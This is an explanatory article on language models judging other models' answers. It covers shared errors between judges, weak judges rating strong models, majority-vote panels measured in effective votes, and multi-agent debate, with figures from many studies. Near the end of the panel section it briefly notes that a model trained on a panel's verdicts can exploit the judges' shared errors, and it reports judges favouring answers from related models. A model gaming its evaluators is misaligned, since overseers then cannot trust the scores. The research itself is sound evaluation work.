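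A less similar judge of the same accuracy reduces the overlap from 9.8% to 8.2%. But if that judge accepts 30% of false claims, the overlap rises to 10.8%, and the developer would do better with the more similar judge. Halving the second judge's error rate reduces the overlap most, even if the correlation stays the same.

The two correlations in the table are close to those measured in real models. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, on true and false claims from five datasets. They judged each claim with a linear probe on a model's activations. With one type of probe, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families. But switching from the same family to different families reduced the share of false claims that both models accepted only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, the correlation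 fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but the share of false claims that both accepted rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

This is partly because two families contributed only one model each. Those two models were less accurate than average and appeared only in pairs from different families. When the researchers left them out, choosing another family reduced the overlap by about one point with the first probe and not at all with the second. The overlap varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer learns more by testing a particular pair than by looking at who made the models.

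Accuracy had a larger effect. When the researchers made the first type of probe accept as many claims as the models' own yes-or-no answers did, the overlap was 9.1% for the probes and 13.3% for the answers. Nearly all of this improvement came from the probes making fewer errors, since their errors were at least as correlated as those in the answers.

The judges had different tasks in the two studies, which may explain why these results seem to conflict with Lu and colleagues' findings. In Gorbett and colleagues' study, neither judge had written the claims, and no model reasoned before giving its verdict. In Lu and colleagues' study, the judge saw only the solver's answers, so every error was one the solver had already missed, which puts a judge with similar habits at a particular disadvantage. Using a model other than the solver as the judge probably brings the greatest benefit, and choosing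 one from another company adds a smaller, less certain benefit.

The formula also explains why stronger models can be better judges even though their errors are more alike. The share of false claims that gets past both judges can't exceed the share that gets past the stricter one. If each judge accepts 10% of false claims, at most 10% get past both, even if their errors are identical. If each accepts 40%, 16% get past both when their errors are independent. But this comparison assumes a fixed set of claims. When the solver becomes stronger, its wrong answers change too, and those that remain are harder to catch.

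A developer can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers by asking judges about contradictory statements. For example, 61 can't be both smaller and larger than 72, so two judges that accept both statements share an error. But the check misses the error if both judges accept only the false statement. Across three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the statements that two models' answers jointly supported were false, but the check could prove only 2% to 11% false.

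### When the judge is weaker than the model it measures

Developers also use judges to estimate a new model's accuracy, and the judge is often weaker than the new model. Kim and colleagues tested this kind of judging by using the answers of each company's most accurate model as the answer key. The judges overrated less accurate models, especially those from the same company, and underrated models more accurate than themselves. When a judge's own answer is wrong, it marks the same error as correct, which raises weaker models' scores, and marks the right answer as wrong, which lowers stronger models' scores.

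*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that, in an extreme case, a judge can completely reverse a ranking when questions have two possible answers. Suppose a judge is right on 80% of the questions, and two better models are right on all of those plus some others, for totals of 85% and 95%. The first model disagrees with the judge on only 5% of the questions, so the judge scores it at 95%. The second disagrees on 15%, so the judge scores it at 85%.

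Some correct answers can repair the bias. The developer lets the judge score a large number of answers, then compares its scores with the true ones on a small sample and applies the average difference:

estimate = average judge score + average of (true score − judge score) on the sample.

This estimate is correct on average, but the sample must be large enough to measure the difference precisely. Dorner and colleagues proved that no unbiased method of this kind can stretch the true labels by a factor of more than

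1 / (1 − ρ²),

where ρ is here the correlation between the judge's scores and the true scores. They also proved that if the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the model's answers, ρ² can't exceed one half. The factor is then at most 2. A developer who would need 1,000 true labels without a judge still needs at least 500 with one, however many verdicts the judge provides.

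In practice, the saving is often smaller. If a model is right 90% of the time, and a judge gives the right verdict on 90% of its correct answers and 90% of its wrong ones, then ρ² is 0.39, the factor is 1.64, and the developer still needs about 610 of the 1,000 labels. A judge that accepts everything would also agree with the truth 90% of the time, but would save no labels.

A stronger judge raises the limit. If the judge makes half as many errors as the model it judges, the factor can reach 4. On MMLU and on MT-Bench, a benchmark that compares chatbots' answers, Dorner and colleagues found that the factor could exceed 2 only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts helped a little.

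The theorem is about measuring a model's average accuracy, so it doesn't prevent a weaker judge from filtering out some wrong answers. It also compares how often the judge is right about answers with how often the model is right about questions. Where checking is much easier than solving, a judge that is weaker at solving can still be right more often than the model, in which case the limit no longer applies.

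### How strong the judge has to be

For small models, a different judge of equal strength may be no better than the solver's own uncertainty at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) compared one signal based on how widely the solver spread its probabilities while answering with two based on a second model's probabilities for the same answer. The last two columns of the table show how often a signal ranked a random right answer above a random wrong one, where guessing gives 50%. For the second model, the table uses the better of its two signals.

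| Solver and its accuracy | Second model and its accuracy | Second model's signal | Solver's own uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B, 39% | Mistral 7B, 66% | 88% | 77% |
| OLMo 7B, 39% | Qwen 7B, 59% | 85% | 77% |
| OLMo 7B, 39% | Llama 3 8B, 67% | 81% | 77% |
| Qwen 7B, 59% | Llama 3 8B, 67% | 75% | 82% |
| Mistral 7B, 66% | Llama 3 8B, 67% | 75% | 85% |

The second model did better than the solver's own uncertainty when it was at least 20 points more accurate than the solver, and worse when the two were nearly equal in accuracy. The models in each pair came from different families. A written verdict after some reasoning might have done better than these signals, but given these results, we shouldn't assume that any outside model of similar size will be an improvement. The results also suggest that the solver's uncertainty can be useful even when its verdicts on its own work are not.

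The benefit of a stronger judge also depends on how hard the problem is. *Variation in Verification* measured difficulty by how often a group of 15 models solved each problem. On problems of medium difficulty, a judge's accuracy rose steadily with its own ability to solve them. On hard mathematics problems, accuracy levelled off at about 65%. This measure gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, so guessing would score 50%. Judges often worked out their own solution for comparison. On the hard problems, this solution contained a mistake in 39% of the cases where the judge rejected a correct answer.

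GPT-4o had little advantage over Qwen2.5 7B as a judge when the solver was strong or the problems were very easy or very hard, because neither judge helped much in those cases. Their gains were mostly 10 points or less. A strong judge helped most when the solver was weaker. On one set of fairly easy problems, Gemma 2 9B scored 10.3 points below Gemma 2 27B, but only 2.5 points below it after GPT-4o filtered both models' answers.

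Results with newer models show that a weaker judge can still be useful, even one from the same family. In *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026), one model defended its answer to a graduate-level science question with three to five separate claims. A second model could accept the answer, reject it or challenge the least convincing claim, for up to 12 turns. It saw the first model's claims and arguments but not its private reasoning. The researchers treated an answer as reliable if the second model accepted it and the first had never changed it.

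With Claude Sonnet 4.6 answering and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 checking, 77% of the answers met this standard, and 84.2% of those were correct, about 30 points more than among the rest. With GPT-5.4 answering and GPT-5.4-mini checking, only 43% met it, but 97.6% of those were correct, 34.8 points more than among the rest. These figures imply verifier gains of about 7 and 20 points. Much of the difference between the pairs may come from GPT-5.4-mini being the stricter checker, since it accepted far fewer answers.

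The same method failed when the questions were too hard for the checker. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the answers accepted by one of the weaker pairs of models were correct 7.1 percentage points less often than the others. When GPT-5.5 answered and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked, the accepted answers were correct 27.9 points more often. These models were stronger and also came from different companies, so Sedoc and colleagues' result doesn't show which difference mattered.

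A weaker checker is therefore useful when it knows enough about the subject to accept right answers clearly more often than wrong ones. A developer has to measure this on the solver's answers, because a checker that catches a weak model's errors may miss most of a strong model's. On questions near the limit of what the solver can do, the checker needs to be about as strong as the solver. The two will then make some of the same errors, and a stronger checker, if one exists, will usually catch more of these than an equally strong one from another company.

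Leading models still differ enough to help check one another's work. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) had DeepSeek-V3.2 write several candidate answers to each question on seven benchmarks. Choosing the answer by agreement with a group of other models gave better results on all seven than letting DeepSeek-V3.2 judge its own candidates. In another test, a group that included Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K2 Thinking also made different enough errors for its agreement to be informative. But both tests used groups of judges, so the results don't separate the benefit of using a different model from that of using several.

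## Does a vote among several judges remove their errors?

A panel combines the separate verdicts of several language models into one, in the hope that together they will catch most of the errors that a single judge would miss. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, argued that a group deciding by majority becomes more reliable as it grows, provided that its members are right more often than not and make their mistakes independently. Panels usually beat their average member but often fail to beat their best one, because language models' mistakes are far from independent.

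### Condorcet's jury theorem

Suppose three judges each give the right verdict 70% of the time, independently of one another. The majority is right when all three are right, which has a probability of 0.7³ = 0.343, or when exactly two are, which has a probability of 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. Together that makes 78%. Five such judges reach 84% and nine reach 90%. For an odd number *n* of judges who are each right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability

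Σ *C*(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), summed over every *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*,

where *C*(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* judges out of *n*. As *n* grows, the result approaches 1 if *p* is above one half and 0 if *p* is below it.

*Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists the theorem's original conditions: each voter picks exactly one of two options, and the voters are equally accurate, right more often than wrong, and independent. Later versions allow unequal accuracy, but correlated votes can reduce the gains from voting.

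For a majority vote to help, judges must be right more than half the time on wrong answers alone, not just on all answers combined. The invented self-check from the previous section accepted 95% of correct answers and 70% of wrong ones, so its verdicts were right 69% of the time overall but only 30% of the time on wrong answers. Three independent judges with the same rates, voting by majority, would accept 99% of correct answers and 78% of wrong ones. If 60% of all answers are correct, the accuracy of the accepted ones falls from 67% with one judge to 66% with three and 62% with nine. Requiring all three judges to agree would raise it to 79%, but would also reject 14% of the correct answers. Since most judges accept too readily, a simple majority is often the wrong rule.

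The margin of a vote also indicates how likely the majority is to be right. If the judges are independent, each is right with probability *p*, and both verdicts were equally likely beforehand, the odds that the majority is right are (*p* / (1 − *p*)) raised to the power of the margin. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) gives the example of 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. An 8–6 majority is right 84% of the time, exactly as often as two such advisers who agree. Even a reliable panel often splits. With 20 advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, but at least two advisers dissent in about 61% of cases.

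Unanimity is harder to interpret, because a unanimous panel looks the same whether its judges are all right or all wrong. Judges that share errors may often all be wrong together, which will seldom happen with independent judges.

### How many votes a panel is worth

The survey statistician Leslie Kish worked out how much correlation reduces the value of a sample. If *n* judges make errors of the same typical size, and ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, the random error in their average verdict has a variance of (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n* times that of a single judge. For *m* independent judges it would be 1 / *m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

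*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured an average correlation of 0.391 among nine leading models. Nine such judges are therefore equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Five are equivalent to 1.95, and a hundred would be equivalent to 2.52. At this correlation, adding more judges can never raise the total above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

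The effective number of votes measures how much an average fluctuates, but it doesn't alone determine how often a majority is right. That also depends on which questions the shared errors fall on. Suppose each judge is right 85% of the time on 75 ordinary questions and 25% of the time on 25 misleading ones, and the judges' mistakes are otherwise independent. Each judge is then right 70% of the time overall. The correlation between two judges' errors is 0.32, so nine judges are worth about 2.5 independent votes.

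| Number of judges | Majority accuracy with fully independent errors | Majority accuracy with 25 misleading questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 74% |
| 9 | 90% | 76% |
| Very many | 100% | 75% |

The vote removes nearly all the errors on the ordinary questions but makes an error almost certain on the misleading ones. A vote among one model's own samples likewise makes an error almost certain where the model holds a false belief. A panel has an advantage because its vote usually goes wrong only when a question misleads most of the models, not just one.

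### The evidence in favour of panels

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4, the usual judge at the time, with a panel of three smaller models from different companies: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. On three sets of factual questions, the judges saw the correct answer and decided whether a model's answer matched it. The researchers measured the judges' agreement with human markers by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. A fourth test used requests from Chatbot Arena, and the judges had no reference answer. For this test, the table shows the correlation between each judge's ranking of models and the ranking from human votes.

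| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 | 0.817 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 | 0.817 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 | 0.883 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 | 0.883 |
| Panel of the three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 | 0.917 |

The panel beat GPT-4 in all four tests, at less than a seventh of the cost. It beat its best member in three of them, by small margins. GPT-4's poor result on Natural Questions was partly due to the prompt, since telling it not to overthink raised its score from 0.627 to 0.725. The three tests with a reference answer also provide little evidence about self-evaluation, where the judge has no reference answer.

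In peer review, the models that write the answers also judge them. Chen, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Scoring, Reasoning, and Selecting the Best!*, had four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answer trivia questions, two sets of mathematics problems and the open-ended requests in AlpacaEval. Each model then scored all four answers, including its own, and the answer with the highest average score was selected. This method, LLM-PeerReview, averaged 67.4% across the four sets, compared with 62.7% for Qwen2.5 7B, the strongest single model. Using whichever model was best on each set would have averaged 65.9%.

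Part of this gain came from having four answers to choose from. With a single model as judge, the chosen answers scored 64.7% on average across the four possible judges and 66.4% with the best one. The panel therefore scored 2.7 points higher than the average single judge and 1 point higher than the best. How the judges saw the answers made a larger difference. On a smaller sample, the panel's choices scored 59.7% when the judges scored each answer alone and 66.8% when they saw three at a time in both orders.

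Letting every available model vote can make the verdicts worse. *Auto-PRE* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) compared the verdicts of seven models, from small open ones to GPT-4, with human preferences on three tasks: news summaries, open questions and dialogue. When the models had to pick the better of two answers, a panel of all seven agreed with people less often than GPT-4 alone did on two of the three tasks. On dialogue, the panel agreed with people 74% of the time and GPT-4 81%.

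The researchers then tested, without human labels, whether each candidate gave the same verdict when the two answers swapped places, preferred a relevant answer to a better-written irrelevant one, and was more confident about easy comparisons than hard ones. A panel of the models that passed was about as good as GPT-4 at picking the better answer. When the judges scored answers one at a time, the panel beat GPT-4 by 4.5 points on average. Only two models, one of them GPT-4, passed on open questions, so the gain there came as much from excluding judges as from combining them.

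*Auto-PRE* also has some of the clearest evidence that panels reduce favouritism. GPT-4 compared answers from GPT-3.5, also an OpenAI model, with those from ChatGLM2 6B, a Chinese model. Where people had preferred the ChatGLM answer or judged the two equal, GPT-4 still chose GPT-3.5's answer 84% of the time on summaries and 88% on open questions. The selected panel did so 65% and 74% of the time.

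In *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten models judged one another's answers in pairs, and the researchers converted the verdicts into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. On 100 requests with human rankings, a single judge's ratings had an average correlation of 0.65 with the human rankings. The plain average of all ten judges' ratings had a correlation of 0.89. Both figures are imprecise because there were only ten models to rank, but the difference is large.

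The researchers also trained a small network to pull each judge's ratings towards the consensus. It raised the judges' average correlation with human judgments to 0.81 and reduced self-preference. Judges had rated their own answers from 21% below to 56% above what the other judges gave them, and the correction narrowed that range to between 15% below and 4% above. But when the researchers removed the network's information about how much each answer resembled the judge's own, the judges agreed even more closely. Their average correlation with human judgments fell to 0.51, lower than with no correction, so greater agreement among judges doesn't show that they are more accurate.

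### Nine judges from seven families

Kohli tested nine judges from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek on four datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it decides which of two hypotheses better explains what happened. One hundred people had labelled each item in these three datasets, and Kohli counted their most frequent label as correct. In RewardBench, which has fixed labels, the judge decides which of two answers to a request is better. Each test used 1,000 items.

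| Dataset | Panel of nine | Best member | Prediction for independent judges | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 2.18 |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 2.35 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 2.48 |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 1.99 |

On MNLI, the panel beat its best member by two items in 1,000, fewer than the 11 items on which the vote was tied and an arbitrary rule picked the label. On the other three datasets, the panel was 2.5 to 6.5 points worse than its best member.

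All nine judges gave the same label on 319 MNLI items and were wrong on 29 of them (9.1%). Kohli calculated that independent judges would have been wrong on only about 0.02%. Unanimous labels were still more accurate than those from split votes, since the panel was right on only 63% of the items where at least one judge disagreed.

Choosing judges from different companies helped very little. The average correlation was about 0.44 between two models from the same family and 0.39 between models from different ones. The three most similar pairs each combined models from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the most accurate judge from each family, the remaining seven were worth 1.93 votes, less than an average set of seven from the same panel. The most accurate judges tended to fail on the same hard items, which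 fits the earlier finding that stronger models make more similar mistakes.

Six of the judges made the vote worse on MNLI. Removing any one of them raised the panel's accuracy, and removing Gemini raised it the most, by 1.3 points. Changing the wording of the prompt, the order of the labels or the randomness of the output barely changed the effective number of votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered that number to 1.94, and the panel's accuracy fell to 69.2%.

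### Cleverer ways to count the votes

More accurate judges' votes should perhaps count for more. For independent judges, the best weight for a judge with accuracy *p* is log(*p* / (1 − *p*)). A judge that is right 90% of the time then gets a weight of about 2.2, and one that is right 70% of the time gets about 0.85, so one 90% judge outvotes two 70% judges.

Kohli tried three methods. The simplest weighted each vote by the judge's accuracy and reached 72.2% on MNLI, compared with 72.0% for equal votes. This was a weak test of weighting because the nine judges' accuracies ranged only from 0.64 to 0.72. With such similar weights, four judges could never outvote five, so the method could do little except settle ties.

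The Dawid–Skene method needs no known answers. It starts with provisional labels, estimates each judge's pattern of errors by comparing its verdicts with those labels, uses the estimates to revise the labels, and repeats until the labels stop changing. If most judges share an error, the method treats that error as the truth and the judge who was right as unreliable. It lowered accuracy on MNLI to 70.7% and raised it on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 89.5%. The gain on AlphaNLI closed about a tenth of the gap between the panel and Kohli's prediction for independent judges.

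The third method used known answers to give less weight to judges whose errors resembled the others'. It raised accuracy on RewardBench from 92.7% to 94.1%, the largest gain on that benchmark, but lowered it on AlphaNLI to 86.2%. No method beat the best single judge on SNLI, AlphaNLI or RewardBench. In LLM-PeerReview, a version of the Dawid–Skene method scored 67.8%, slightly better than the 67.4% from a plain average. Its four judges differed more in ability, so there was more to gain from weighting them.

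### Better than the average, worse than the best

Newer models show the same pattern on legal questions. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. A majority vote of all 15 models answered 84.3% correctly, which was about 10 points better than the average model (74.6%) and about 6 points worse than the best one, Gemini 3.1 Pro (90.5%).

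At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and the researchers concluded that the models collectively contained the knowledge needed to answer them but that no vote could extract it. The figure is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because if 15 people who knew no law guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right on 98.7% of the questions.

Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This is better evidence of shared error, although questions that only one model missed may have raised the figure. Three of the ten hardest questions were also unfair, because two relied on a document that the models hadn't received and one was ambiguous.

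A panel can be more accurate than its average member but less accurate than its best. Suppose judge A is right on 90 of 100 questions and judges B and C are right on 70 each, for an average of about 77. B and C are both wrong on 20 questions, and on 15 of these A is right but they outvote it. On five questions outside those 20, A is wrong and B and C outvote it with the right answer. On every other question that A gets right, at least one other judge agrees, so the vote is right on 90 − 15 + 5 = 80 questions.

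Ali (2026), in *Quantifying Diversity of Thought*, worked out this trade exactly for a stronger and a weaker model that pool their votes. Let *r* be the share of questions that only the weaker model gets right, and Δ the stronger model's lead in accuracy. The share that only the stronger one gets right is then always *r* + Δ. The change in accuracy from adding the weaker model is approximately

α × *r* − γ × (*r* + Δ),

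where α is the share of the possible rescues that succeed and γ is the share of the endangered right answers that the vote loses. Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, rarely change and add only a small correction.

Ali tested this on pairs drawn from ten open models with 20 to 31 billion parameters. Each model answered every question 24 times. On 3,000 graduate-level questions, with the weaker model's votes counting for 40% of the total, the pairs made about a third of the possible rescues and lost about a sixth of the endangered answers. At those rates, adding the weaker model helps only if *r* is at least about as large as Δ. For example, if the weaker model can rescue 4% of the questions, adding it loses about 1 point when it trails by 10 points and gains about a third of a point when it trails by 2.

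In practice, 20 of the 45 pairs gained on those questions, the best by 2.7 points. With equal votes, the average pair lost 0.8 points. On 98 digital forensics tasks, where the models differed more in ability, 35 of the 45 pairs did not improve with any weight that Ali tried. A weak judge can therefore make a panel worse even when its errors differ from those of the other judges.

### How far the negative results go

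Comparing a panel with its best member is a severe test, because a developer usually doesn't know in advance which member is best. The best member was Qwen3 32B on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI. A developer who chose Claude for its SNLI result would have got 68.3% on MNLI, compared with the panel's 72.0%. If the developer has no known answers to choose by, the fairer comparison is with the average judge, which scored 67.5% on MNLI, and the panel is a useful improvement on that.

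A developer who has a few hundred known answers could usually detect a difference as large as the 6.5 points on SNLI, and running one judge is cheaper than running nine.

A more basic objection is that, on three of Kohli's datasets, a judge was counted as wrong whenever it disagreed with the most frequent human label, even if people were divided. Of the 51 MNLI items that all nine judges missed, 36 were in the most ambiguous third of the items, and on 22 no label had the support of half the people. Kohli also estimated that ten human labels per item were worth only 4.0 to 5.8 votes. Kohli drew those labels independently in the calculation, so the shortfall came entirely from ambiguous items on which many people chose a label other than the most frequent one.

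The judges may also have read the labels differently from the people. The models had to answer "entailment", "neutral" or "contradiction" without definitions. Only 16.5% of the items counted as contradictions, yet about half of the 51 shared failures were items the judges wrongly called contradictions. If all nine models use a broader sense of "contradiction", the formula counts one difference in interpretation as many shared mistakes.

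Ambiguity can't fully explain this result, however. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 independent votes. On RewardBench, which has fixed labels and doesn't use these three categories, they were worth 1.99.

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, compared the spread of a panel's labels on each item with the spread of people's labels, which doesn't require a single correct label. If people divide 60 to 40 on an item and the panel does too, the panel has made no error by this measure. They then calculated how many randomly chosen people would match the human spread as closely as the panel did.

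On the same three kinds of task, 32 judges were equivalent to 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 people when the measure allowed for ambiguity, compared with 2.0 to 2.2 votes when it assumed a single correct label. The researchers estimated that a panel with any number of similar judges added would be equivalent to at most 4.0 people.

Kohli's prediction for independent judges is probably too high a target. It accounts for difficulty by grouping items by how much people disagreed about them, but an item that is clear to people can still mislead most models. Such items may explain much of the gap that remains between the prediction and the panel's actual accuracy. The cause matters little to a developer, because the vote is wrong either way.

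Most of the negative results, including those from three of Kohli's datasets and the Colombian questions, also come from tests in which the models answered questions instead of judging answers. Where checking is easier than answering, judges may be less likely to share the solver's mistake. But on RewardBench, where the models judged answers, the panel still performed worse than its best member.

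### Quirks and shared errors

A vote works best on errors that only one judge makes. If one of five judges adds a point to its own answers, the average score for those answers rises by only 0.2 points. In the study by Verga and colleagues, single judges overrated some models and underrated others on questions that took several searches to answer. The differences between judge and human scores had a standard deviation of 6.1 points for GPT-3.5 and 2.2 for the panel. Such a panel is a sensible choice for ranking models from several companies, where favouritism towards one model would distort the result. It helps less when several of the judges are related to that model, because judges also give higher marks to models that resemble them.

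A vote among runs of the same model can remove some errors if each run uses a different prompt. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) describes a system that classifies the speakers at city council meetings from audio recordings. Three runs of the same model, each with different examples or context, were right 84.7%, 85.2% and 86.7% of the time, and their majority vote was right 87.7% of the time. The runs must have made some different mistakes, but a mistake that all three make would survive the vote.

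Errors that most of the judges share also survive the vote, and the panel's agreement makes them look better supported than a single judge's verdict would. A model trained on the panel's verdicts can exploit these errors, as happened with the unanimous panel described earlier.

### Testing a panel before relying on it

A developer can measure how much the errors of a panel's judges overlap by giving them answers whose correctness is already known. Kohli's estimate stabilized after 200 to 300 items. For filtering, the important items are wrong answers from the model that the panel will judge, but a random sample may contain few of them. If the model is right 93% of the time, a sample of 300 answers will include only about 21 wrong ones.

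The simplest check is to count the wrong answers that every judge accepts and compare the total with what independent errors would produce, as in the LiveCodeBench test described earlier. The Kish formula condenses the same information into an effective number of votes. Kohli advises caution when this number is less than half the number of judges. But that ratio depends on panel size, so the correlation itself is easier to compare between panels. At a correlation of 0.391, three judges have a ratio of 0.56, which is above the threshold, and nine judges have a ratio of 0.24, which is below it, although the nine have the higher effective number of votes.

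Correlation alone doesn't show whether a vote will help. In Ali's experiments, the raw correlation between two models barely predicted the gain from combining them, because each model's accuracy also matters. A version adjusted for accuracy did much better on the largest dataset but was unreliable on the others. Where each model had answered at least twice, testing the vote on labelled questions ranked the pairs better than Ali's formula did. Evaluations should therefore report the panel's accuracy alongside each member's accuracy on the same items.

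Such a test can also improve the choice of members. Li and colleagues examined every possible panel of five or seven from their 32 judges. On each of four datasets, some panels were both more accurate and more diverse than the panel of the most accurate judges. Replacing at most two members of that panel was enough to produce a better one. The replaced judges ranked among the top six in accuracy and their replacements ranked 15th or lower, so the benefit came from removing strong judges that duplicated one another. Accuracy rose by only 0.1 to 1.1 points, so a developer should confirm the gains on fresh items.

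When the correct answers aren't known, votes are only weak evidence of whether judges share errors. Sasahara and colleagues suggest comparing how often a panel splits with how often independent judges of the same accuracy would split. Fewer splits than expected may mean that the judges share errors, but easy questions also produce fewer splits, and the votes alone aren't enough to tell which is the cause.

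## Does discussion among models correct errors or spread them?

In a discussion, each model sees the others' answers, usually with their reasoning, and may change its own before the votes are counted. A model with the right answer can then persuade a wrong majority, which is impossible when models vote independently. But one model's mistake can also spread to the others, so errors that began independently become correlated. Researchers usually call this procedure multi-agent debate, although the models are not assigned sides. Most tests of it have models answer questions, but models acting as judges could exchange verdicts in the same way.

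### One round of discussion

Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, introduced the standard version:

1. Several copies of a model answer a question independently.
2. A program shows each copy the others' answers and reasoning, and asks for an updated answer.
3. Step 2 repeats for a set number of rounds.
4. The most common final answer becomes the group's answer.

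In one of their examples, a cube has a positive whole number on each face. Each corner gets the product of the three faces that meet there, and the corners add up to 1,001. Three copies of ChatGPT were asked for the sum of the faces and answered 18, 1,001 and 31, so a vote would have been tied. After one round of discussion, all three gave the right answer, 31. The published example leaves out their reasoning, but a short argument could have persuaded the two that were wrong. The corner total equals the product of the three sums of opposite faces, and 1,001 is 7 × 11 × 13, so the faces add up to 7 + 11 + 13 = 31.

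A model can also give up a right answer. *One Axis, No Brake* (Hu, 2026) describes how Qwen2.5 7B correctly answered that an ice cube melts in a hand because heat moves from the hand to the ice. It switched to the reverse after reading a summary that contained no argument, only a count showing that three other models had all chosen that answer.

The early results were promising. Du and colleagues used three copies of ChatGPT and two rounds of discussion. On arithmetic, a single copy was right 67% of the time, a vote 69% and a discussion 82%. On school mathematics, the figures were 77%, 81% and 85%, but with only 100 problems, the difference between the vote and the discussion was within the margin of error. On a set of 20 problems, ChatGPT solved 14 alone and Google's Bard solved 11, and they solved 17 after discussion. The researchers also saw groups settle confidently on wrong answers.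 The discussion took more computation than the vote because each copy answered more than once.

### Discussion against a vote

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) tested whether five copies of a model did better by discussing their answers or by only voting on them. Across seven benchmarks, one copy of Qwen2.5 7B averaged 72.1%, while five copies averaged 73.8% after two rounds of discussion, 70.5% after five, and 76.9% with a vote. Five copies of Llama 3.1 8B averaged 69.3% after two rounds and 72.4% with a vote. Qwen's result depended heavily on arithmetic, where it scored 99% with a vote and 76% after two rounds of discussion. Without arithmetic, Qwen did about equally well either way, but Llama still did better with a vote, which also required fewer answers.

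*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) reports a larger test, on 23 open models with 0.6 to 109 billion parameters. Three copies of a model answered in each of three rounds of discussion. The test compared this with a vote among nine independent answers from the same model, so both methods used nine answers.

| Questions | One answer | Discussion | Vote among nine |
|---|---|---|---|
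| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Discussion clearly beat a single answer, but the vote did as well as discussion or better. Discussion also used 3.4 times as many tokens, because each copy reread the others' answers.

Ferreira and colleagues found a technical fault that may have made discussion look worse in other studies too. Models that reason at length produced transcripts too long for the space available, then returned empty answers, which counted as wrong. Before the fix, discussion scored 1.8 points lower than the vote on average, and afterwards the difference was almost zero.

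### Why discussion need not raise accuracy

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a simple mathematical model. Each language model has a weight for every possible answer, and its chance of giving an answer is that answer's share of the total weight. Whenever it sees an answer, including its own, it adds 1 to that answer's weight.

Suppose five copies each start with a weight of 4 on the right answer and 6 on a wrong one, so each has a 40% chance of being right. On average, two of the five answers will be right. The weights become 6 and 9, and the chance of being right is still 6/15, or 40%. If four answers happen to be right, it rises to 53%, and if only one is, it falls to 33%, but the gains and losses balance out over all possible rounds. In general, if the total weight is *A*, the chance of being right is *p* and each copy sees *n* answers, the expected chance after a round is

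(*A* × *p* + *n* × *p*) / (*A* + *n*) = *p*.

This quantity is a martingale, meaning its expected next value equals its present value. The result holds only if the answers a model sees are, on average, as accurate as its own, as they are when the models are identical copies.

This also explains how discussion can do worse than a vote. If five independent models each have a 60% chance of being right, their majority is right 68% of the time. If they talk until they all agree, and talking doesn't change their expected accuracy, the agreed answer is right only 60% of the time. On a question where each has a 40% chance, discussion does better than the vote, because the agreed answer is right 40% of the time and the majority only 32%.

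The argument's weakness is that it assumes models count answers and ignore the reasons for them. A model that could recognise good reasoning would become more accurate through discussion. In the experiments, though, the average accuracy of individual members stayed roughly flat from round to round, so changes from wrong to right answers must have been largely offset by changes from right to wrong.

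Choi and colleagues also tested what would happen if models never abandoned a right answer. They froze each right answer as soon as a model gave it, which is possible only when the right answers are known. This raised Qwen's average after five rounds from 70.8% to 82.9%. Two practical rules that favoured the previous round's majority answer reached 76.3% at best, just below the plain vote.

### Mixing different models

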